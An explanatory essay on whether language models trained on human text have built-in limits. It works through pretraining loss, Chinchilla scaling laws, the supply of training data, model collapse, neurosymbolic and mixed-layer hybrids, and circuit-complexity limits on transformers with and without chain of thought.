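# The limits of training AI on all human text, and what hybrid systems add

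## How language models learn from text, and what a hybrid system is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other chatbots have billions of them. Developers train the network on trillions of words, most of them from the web, adjusting the parameters until its predictions fit the text. Any knowledge the network has of grammar or the world comes from this training, since nobody writes grammar rules or facts into it.

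Critics of this method tend to argue that a system that finds patterns in human writing has built-in limits that neither more text nor more computing power will remove. They also tend to argue that joining the network to something that works differently could lift those limits. Vaishak Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, gives a simple example in *Beyond Large Language Models*. A language model that can run computer code can do a sum and check the result, instead of producing the answer by matching it to patterns in text. Belle cautions that the most prominent examples of this approach come from competition mathematics, where the rules are fixed and a program can verify each answer, and that less formal problems are harder. Someone could also accept that the limits exist but doubt the remedy, or think that a remedy works for one limit but not another.

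### Pretraining, step by step

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's regular snapshots of the web. Developers delete duplicates, boilerplate and pages that an automatic filter scores as poor, then add books, Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. "All human text" is an exaggeration, because the filters remove a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that people in the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of what remains. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who published every stage of their models' training in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining.

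Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network works through them one position at a time. Most language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with the ones before it. After the last layer, the network gives each token in the vocabulary a score as a candidate for what comes next. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

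Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Suppose the network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Training needs a measure of how bad that prediction was. The measure, called the loss, is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really does come next, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the text continues with "all", the loss on this token is −ln(0.44), or about 0.82. Had the network given "all" a probability of only 0.08, the loss would have been −ln(0.08), or about 2.53, roughly three times as much. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and as the probability falls towards zero the loss grows without bound, so confident mistakes are the expensive ones. When researchers speak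 of a model's loss they mean the average of this number over many tokens.

The last step is to change the parameters. For each parameter, a procedure called backpropagation works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, and the training program then nudges the parameter in the direction that lowers it. In the example, these nudges raise the score of "all" in proportion to the gap between its predicted probability and 1, which is 0.56, and lower the other three scores in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them. The program then repeats the cycle with the next batch of text. The text already contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it, which makes training on trillions of tokens feasible.

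To produce text, the trained network runs the same computation. A program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

A network can learn quite a lot by predicting words. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples is the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2". A network that gives a high probability to the last token has learned a little arithmetic, and one that correctly completes "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned a fact about literature. Sentences that begin "The professor said that he" can also teach it that professors are men. The loss formula contains only the probability of the token that came next, not whether the sentence is true or how the network arrived at its prediction. The loss is therefore the same whether the network memorised the square root or calculated it. Much of the suspicion about text-trained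 systems starts from this fact, but a network could still learn to calculate, since with enough different sums in the text, that may be the most efficient way to predict them.

### From base model to working system

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot or agent in several steps. They first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked the better one. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the model produces outputs and those that earn a reward become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Much of this training teaches the model to write a chain of thought, intermediate text that it produces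 before its answer and can build on. Finally, developers wrap the model in software that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory or a code interpreter, and that runs it in a loop until a task is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of over 100 experts, calls this software "scaffolding"; it is also commonly called a harness. According to the report, earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and training runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use.

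Training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that writes a chain of thought took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 high-end chips, with about 47 days spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it. Late in the base model's training, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed in instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare it for the later stages. Testing a recent base model therefore doesn't quite test what a model can learn from ordinary human writing alone.

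### Three meanings of "hybrid"

The word "hybrid" has at least three meanings in arguments about language models, and evidence for one kind of hybrid may be irrelevant to another.

Most often it means a neurosymbolic system, one that joins a neural network to explicit symbols and rules. Symbolic AI is the older tradition of the field. Its programs work through logic, if–then rules or step-by-step search, and a person can read why they reached a conclusion. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, separates two ways of joining the traditions. The parts can stay distinct and pass results to each other, as when a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, examines what a language model has written. Or the rules can go into the network itself. At a conference in 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz offered a finer division, which many surveys still use:

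1. *Symbolic Neuro symbolic*: an ordinary neural network, which converts symbols such as words into lists of numbers and computes with those.
2. *Symbolic[Neuro]*: a symbolic problem-solver that calls on a network for some decisions, as in Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, where a network picks out promising moves for a search procedure to explore.
3. *Neuro|Symbolic*: a network and a symbolic program side by side, for instance one that recognises the objects in a picture and one that reasons about how they are arranged.
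4. *Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro*: a network whose training follows symbolic rules, so that the knowledge ends up in its parameters.
5. *Neuro_Symbolic*: a network whose loss includes the rules, so that training penalises outputs that break them.
6. *Neuro[Symbolic]*: a network with symbolic reasoning fully built in, an ideal that by Kautz's own account no existing system had reached.

The boundaries between the types are not sharp. According to *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Kautz first presented types 4 and 5 as one type. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points to several newer schemes, none of which the whole field accepts.

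One hope for type 3 systems is that they will learn from fewer examples. In one such system, the researcher Jiayuan Mao used a network to recognise objects such as a red rubber ball or a green glass cube, and a symbolic algorithm to answer questions such as whether one was behind the other. In the November 2025 Scientific American article *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Mao says that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. The combined system needed a tenth of that, and with a hundredth it still reached 92%. But the symbolic algorithm helped a lot because a programmer can write down an exact definition of "behind", which isn't possible for most of what people talk about.

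Kautz's type 1 has a different problem, because it makes every language model neurosymbolic by definition. D'Avila Garcez rejects that, arguing that having symbols as input and output is not enough, but does count the combination of a language model that writes a program and the machinery that executes it. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, likewise count code interpreters inside LLM-based systems as a neurosymbolic approach, though they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a dedicated logic solver. If they are right, many chatbots now on sale are already hybrids. Their successes are then weak evidence of what text-trained networks can do alone, or of how much the symbolic part contributed, until someone tests the system without that part.

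Other writers use "hybrid" to mean a text-trained model that also learns in some other way. Reinforcement learning is the most common addition, and by this definition nearly every leading chatbot is a hybrid too. Another is training on video or on the results of a robot's actions to build a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change. Neither requires anyone to write down rules about the world, which appeals to people who distrust symbolic AI. A symbolic program can still shape the network, though, when a test suite or a proof assistant decides which outputs earn a reward, even if that program plays no part once the finished model is answering questions. Jurafsky and Martin expect that learning from real-world interaction can produce more powerful models, but they call text alone "remarkably useful".

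Engineers who design networks use "hybrid" more narrowly, for a single network that mixes types of layer. Attention layers can access any earlier token, but the computation they need grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token. This needs much less computation on long texts and is better suited to tracking a changing situation, but the summary loses details that the model may later have to copy exactly. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture by rebuilding the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with three recurrent layers for every attention layer and changing little else. The mixed network reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pretraining it was slightly worse than the original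 at code and general question answering, but a further training stage of 100 billion tokens closed the gap.

Such mixtures are now common. Sebastian Raschka's *attention mechanism distribution* lists 15 models with downloadable weights that pair attention with one family of recurrent-style layers. His *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers of this kind and 24 of another type of attention. A network with mixed layers still learns by predicting the next token of the same text. Mixing layers may bear on complaints about how much a transformer can compute or how much text it needs, but it doesn't address the complaint that text is the wrong thing to learn from.

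### The main positions

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked its members whether neural networks alone will be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. The vast majority said no, according to Scientific American. The answers reflect what specialists believed in early 2025, before the systems of 2026 existed. Those who say no also disagree about what is missing.

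The majority rejected the view, which its opponents call "scaling is all you need", that larger networks with more data and computing power will be enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known advocate of neurosymbolic AI, holds that reliable reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn, and wants machines to learn from video and action how the physical world behaves. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake" and that systems should learn from their own experience. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that no such system can succeed, whatever its builders add.

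## How far more text and more computing power go

The view that scaling is all you need draws on a pattern that researchers have measured many times. When they train the same kind of network at larger sizes, its loss falls along a smooth curve. They can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a big one. Critics of scaling also cite these laws, because they show how quickly the resources needed for each further improvement grow.

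### The formula, term by term

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

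The term A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, and it corresponds to the entropy of the text, the part that nobody could predict from the words before. For example, a story may call its next character Ann or Ruth, and no amount of training would reveal which name it will be. Since e^1.69 is about 5.4, even an ideal predictor would be as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

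DeepMind, where Hoffmann worked, already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same computing power to train Chinchilla, a network a quarter of the size, on over four times as much text. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This work led to the rule that parameters and text should increase in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

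The exponent b determines how much extra text helps. Halving the data term requires doubling D^b, so D has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is about 12 when b = 0.28. Starting from Chinchilla, the first halving takes 17 trillion tokens and lowers the loss by 0.08. The second takes about 200 trillion and lowers it by 0.04. The third would take about 2,400 trillion and lower it by 0.02.

These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their new estimate of b is 0.366. At that value, halving the data term takes about 6.7 times the text, and three halvings from Chinchilla take about 410 trillion tokens. Their estimate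 of E is also higher, at 1.82, and Chinchilla's data term drops from 0.163 to 0.075. Adding text therefore shrinks the data term faster than Hoffmann's constants imply, but there is less left to gain from it. The 20-to-1 rule still holds after the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust.

Any calculation with hundreds of trillions of tokens extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs that produced it. The curve also depends on how the network is built. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, added layers to a transformer partway through training and found that this changed the exponent, which most researchers had thought design changes could not do. The reduction in computation is modest so far but grows with scale. At 10^20 arithmetic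 operations, their network needed 1.55 times less computation than a standard transformer to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10^21 it needed 1.8 times less, and they project 2.7 times less at 10^25.

### Why a lower loss is not an ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. The step that makes a proof work may take up a dozen tokens among thousands. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting better at names and formatting, or get much better at proofs while its loss hardly changes. The formula doesn't predict the loss at which a model will learn to do long division.

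Recent disclosures make it possible to compare the two. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, where he is chief scientist. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, one that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not register what reinforcement learning adds later. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

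| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, which is far more predictable than prose, so they can be well below Hoffmann's E. The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Lower loss does seem to help when the later training is similar, since GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o and neither had the heavy training in written-out reasoning that produced o1 and o3. But nobody has a reliable way to convert a drop in loss into a gain in score.

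### The stock of human text

The amount of text that exists limits how many more halvings are possible. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for the quality of the text and its possible reuse. If training sets kept growing at the same pace, they expected them to match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 the group had expected good text to run out before 2026. It later revised the date because of evidence that carefully filtered web pages work well and that repetition does less harm than it had assumed.

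The first year of that window is now almost over. The leading companies seldom publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much of the stock those companies have used. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens amount to 2% of Epoch's central estimate. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that the leading models use tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The top of that range overlaps with the estimated stock, but such totals can include repeated and machine-written text.

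Companies also have a reason to use far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. The rule minimises the cost of training but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) put leading models at up to 100 times the recommended ratio. This makes text run short sooner. Even so, the losses of the leading companies' models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, so if the companies are short of text, they have found ways to work around it.

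### Making the text go further

Better selection of training text has made a large measurable difference. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Recent collections draw on the whole web and use a classifier to pick out pages likely to improve a model. At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for big networks, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. We can also learn little from their result about inventions whose main value is making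 very large training runs possible. The gains from filtering a fixed collection are also limited.

Developers can also train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over a text are almost as good as the same quantity of fresh text. After that the benefit falls quickly, and by around 40 passes another pass adds nothing. The network starts to overfit, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

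The standard defence is regularisation, which covers techniques that make memorising harder. One of them, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only parameters supported by repeated patterns in the text stay large. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2026), Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. The best weight decay was about 30 times stronger than usual. Combined with repetition, larger networks and averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks, it matched their baseline with an estimated 5.17 times less text. The experiment used only 200 million tokens, and the 5.17 figure is based on where the fitted curves level off, which no actual run reached. Based on those curves, the advantage should persist with more text.

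Network design can also help. Chen and colleagues took a network that runs the same block of layers several times and trained it for ten passes on 100 million tokens. Looping adds steps of computation without adding parameters that could store memorised text. The looped network matched the best loss of a well-tuned standard design with 2.2 times less computation. All these methods use computing power, which is still growing, to make up for a supply of text that is hardly growing.

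### Synthetic text and model collapse

Developers can also have language models write new training text. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The output deteriorated over the generations, and a prompt about medieval church architecture eventually produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

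Model collapse begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose an expression appears on average once in a million tokens, and a model with exactly the right probabilities writes a million tokens. The chance that the expression never occurs is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't occur, the next model, trained on that text, has no example to learn from and is unlikely to produce it. Each generation loses more unusual cases this way, while errors in the model's probabilities add up.

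This experiment replaced the human text at every step, which no developer has a reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, the damage was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the last. If the new data join the old, the error after n generations is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They saw the same contrast when they trained small language models. Developers can keep the human text they have already collected, so collapse in Shumailov's sense is avoidable. The spread of unlabelled machine text on the web is a somewhat different problem, because it makes new human writing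 harder to find.

Avoiding collapse keeps a model's error bounded but does not by itself improve the model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang and colleagues, found that training on web text that a model had rephrased was no faster than training on the original. But a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Rephrasing adds no facts about the world, so the gain presumably comes from presenting the same content in more varied and cleaner forms. Generated text can add information that the original collection lacked when a program can check the output, as it can with solutions to mathematical problems.

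### People learn from far less

Patel's essay compares these amounts of text with what a person takes in. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. Patel finds a similar gap in driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's whole life so far as preparation.

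A common reply is that evolution did the human equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. On this view, evolution could have set up the learning procedure but could not have stored the learned content. Another reply is that people also see and touch things, which Patel estimates raises the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. He answers that people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent. That is a good argument that neither vision nor hearing is indispensable on its own, but a weaker one against the importance of the senses taken together, since a blind child still hears, handles objects and feels what happens to them.

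Larger networks need less text to reach a given loss, but the scaling formula implies that even an infinitely large one would not close the gap. When a developer divides a budget between parameters and text in the best way, a times the model term equals b times the data term. With Hoffmann's constants, the model term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large network would have no model term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large without raising the total loss. That reduces the text needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. With the corrected constants the factor is about 7, and Patel rounds it to 10. None of these is close to 50,000, even when multiplied by the fivefold saving of Kim and colleagues, which already relies partly on larger networks.

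The calculation is good evidence that enlarging today's networks will not make them learn from as little text as people do, though a design that doesn't follow this formula might have a different curve. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because a leading model's training text covers medicine, law, dozens of languages and most programming tools, and no one who has encountered 200 million tokens knows all that. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to match only what one educated adult knows. Patel partly answers this by arguing that the inefficiency persists after pretraining. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers.

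A model that learns very inefficiently can still be worth building, because its developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Patel accepts this for common tasks. The inefficiency is still a disadvantage where examples are scarce, as in a new field or a company's peculiar way of working.

### Has scaling hit a wall?

For some years, OpenAI's pretraining seemed to have reached a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes how little the pretraining loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since,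 seven times as fast. Anthropic's figures, which use a different scale, show a similar pattern. They stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and later to 0.237 with Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November is at 0.225.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the bend in OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Anthropic's separate data make an artifact less likely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's curve as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving, but would like to see the same losses plotted against the computation used. A plot against dates cannot show whether the improvement came from bigger training runs or better methods.

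According to 机器之心's account of his article, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main driver of growth in model capabilities in the past few years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the total includes training after pretraining. A commenter there adds that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

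Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so 10^26 operations would be enough to train a network of 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, at the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters. That much text is well within Epoch's estimate of the stock. The same number of operations would train a 100-billion-parameter network on 167 trillion tokens, more than half of the estimated stock.

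Kaplan's claim seems to contradict Patel and Han, who credit data with most of the gains, but part of the conflict is over what "algorithmic progress" means. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the term usually covers any reduction in the computation needed for a given ability, including reductions from better data. Methods are also hard to separate cleanly from scale, because some show their full benefit only in large runs. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the transformer needed about 6 times less computation than the older design it replaced at 10^15 operations, and 28 times less at 10^17. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

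The figures from 2026 show that pretraining still produces better models, so it has not hit a "wall" in the sense of progress having stopped. The word fits better if it means that the same recipe gives ever smaller returns with more text and more chips, as the scaling formula has implied since 2022. Kaplan's account agrees well with this, because it credits most of the recent gains to changes in the recipe. This only partly supports the case for hybrid systems, since the improved recipes still train a network to predict tokens, and the lower pretraining losses were achieved without a logic engine or a robot. Those losses also don't show whether some problems need more steps of computation than a transformer can carry out, however well it predicts.

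## How much a model can compute before it answers

A transformer does the same amount of work for every token it writes. A model with 60 layers runs all 60 for each token, whether the token completes a cliché or gives the answer to a long sum. A layer can perform a vast number of operations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. A problem that requires many steps in a strict order can therefore need more steps than the network can perform for one token, no matter how many parameters it has or how well it was trained.

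Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper limits on the number of consecutive steps Google's Gemma 3 models can use to produce one token. They allowed each arithmetic operation at most two inputs, so adding eight numbers takes three steps: the first leaves four sums, the second two and the third one. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the limit is 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens in the text. The limit is therefore 11,522 steps for a text of 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for one of 131,072, an increase of about 1% for a text 128 times as long.

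This number has not risen much over the years. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that a similar measure has grown slowly in models with downloadable weights. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023.

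### Following five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a text describes a long series of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE. Swapping positions 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, with cup A in position 5. In the opposite order, the same swaps give ABEDC and then EBADC, with cup A in position 3. Because the order matters, counting how often each swap occurs is not enough to work out where the cups end up. A light switch is easier to track, because its final state depends only on its starting state and whether the number of presses is odd or even, and a network can count all the presses at once.

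A person would follow the cups one swap at a time. A machine that can do many things at once can work faster, because any series of swaps amounts to a single rearrangement of the row, and five cups have only 120 arrangements. The machine can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs until one rearrangement is left. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the number of layers in a transformer stays the same.

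A transformer that must answer as soon as it has read the text cannot follow the cups through an arbitrarily long series. The exact result has two parts. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length, and whose gates can each test whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's internal values grows at most with the logarithm of the input's length. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, extended the result to far higher precision than any real system uses.

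For the cups, *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) draws on a theorem David Barrington proved in 1989. The theorem implies that following swaps of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If a transformer could follow five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is this hard. With four, the rearrangements break down into simpler parts that behave like the light switch, and counting is enough.

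Following cups has the same structure as following a computer program that swaps the values of variables, a chess game recorded only as "from this square to that one", or a story whose characters trade possessions.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. A transformer can process every position of a training text at once because no position has to wait for the final result of an earlier one. They speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel will have a similar limit.

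### Writing the steps down

The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the row of cups after every swap. Each new row then depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so a few layers can easily compute it. The text serves as memory, and every new token adds another full pass through the network.

How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. The table combines results from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

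| Tokens of reasoning for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still nothing outside TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including following the cups |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is a power of n |
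| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can solve at all |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that a transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, sometimes for slightly unusual versions of the transformer, but not that training will find them.

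Reasoning in text is also slow and expensive, because a model can read a thousand tokens in parallel but must write them one after another. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave current models documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 27,700 tokens of reasoning per document, or 28 per swap, and took 136 seconds at a computed cost of 33 cents.

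Long chains also require high accuracy at each step. If a model's mistakes are independent and never corrected, it needs to get about 99.99% of its steps right to have a 90% chance of a correct answer after 1,000 swaps. Models can reread and correct their work, so the real requirement is less strict, but a single misread swap that goes unnoticed still puts someone in the wrong room.

### Layers that carry a state forward

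Recurrent layers seem like a natural remedy because their fixed-size summary of the text could hold the current row of cups. Classical recurrent networks can follow the cups with a single layer, but they are slow to train on long texts because each update has to wait for the one before. Newer designs restrict the updates so that a computer can combine them in pairs, as it can with swaps.

Some restrictions on how a model updates its summary remove its advantage over transformers. In the 2024 paper, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, are limited to TC⁰, just as transformers are. S4 applies the same update at every token, and Mamba only scales each number in its summary separately.

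In Olmo Hybrid, the mixed network from Merrill and colleagues, the recurrent layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Leaving aside a factor that makes old content fade, each token multiplies the summary by the matrix

I − 2βkkᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a list of numbers that sets a direction, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The network calculates k and β from the token. Suppose that the summary contains the numbers 3 and 7, and that k is (1, −1)/√2. As β approaches 1, the matrix turns (3, 7) into (7, 3), which is a swap. The original Gated DeltaNet has β where this formula has 2β. The furthest it can go in the same direction is to replace both numbers with their average, giving (5, 5), and the information about which was which is gone.

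Attention is still useful, because a fixed-size summary can't hold a long list. Merrill and colleagues describe a program that stores a long list of ones and zeros, swaps five variables that point to places in the list, and then looks up one of those places. They proved that a network with both attention and recurrent layers can do this for any number of swaps and a list of any length. A recurrent network alone cannot, and neither can a transformer if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In tests on small trained networks, the mixed network remained almost perfect up to 128 swaps. Without the doubling of β, it got 57% right at that length, where guessing would get about 50%.

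The full-sized Olmo Hybrid needed less training text than its transformer counterpart and handled long inputs better. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for the transformer, when both models had the same long-text training. With a newer method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

Merrill and colleagues suggest why the ability to follow swaps should help with ordinary text. They treat language as a collection of many small tasks. A network that has no compact way to do one of these tasks must memorise separate cases, which leaves fewer parameters and examples for the others.

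Their own results give mixed support to this explanation. The version without the doubling did badly on swaps, but its loss on ordinary text fell about as fast with scale. The benchmark scores don't fit the explanation well either. Following variables should matter most in code, yet after the second stage of training Olmo Hybrid scored 32.9 on code and the transformer 32.1. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam, Olmo Hybrid scored 43.1 and the transformer 36.6. Coding benchmarks test much besides following variables, so this isn't decisive, but some of the gain probably has another cause.

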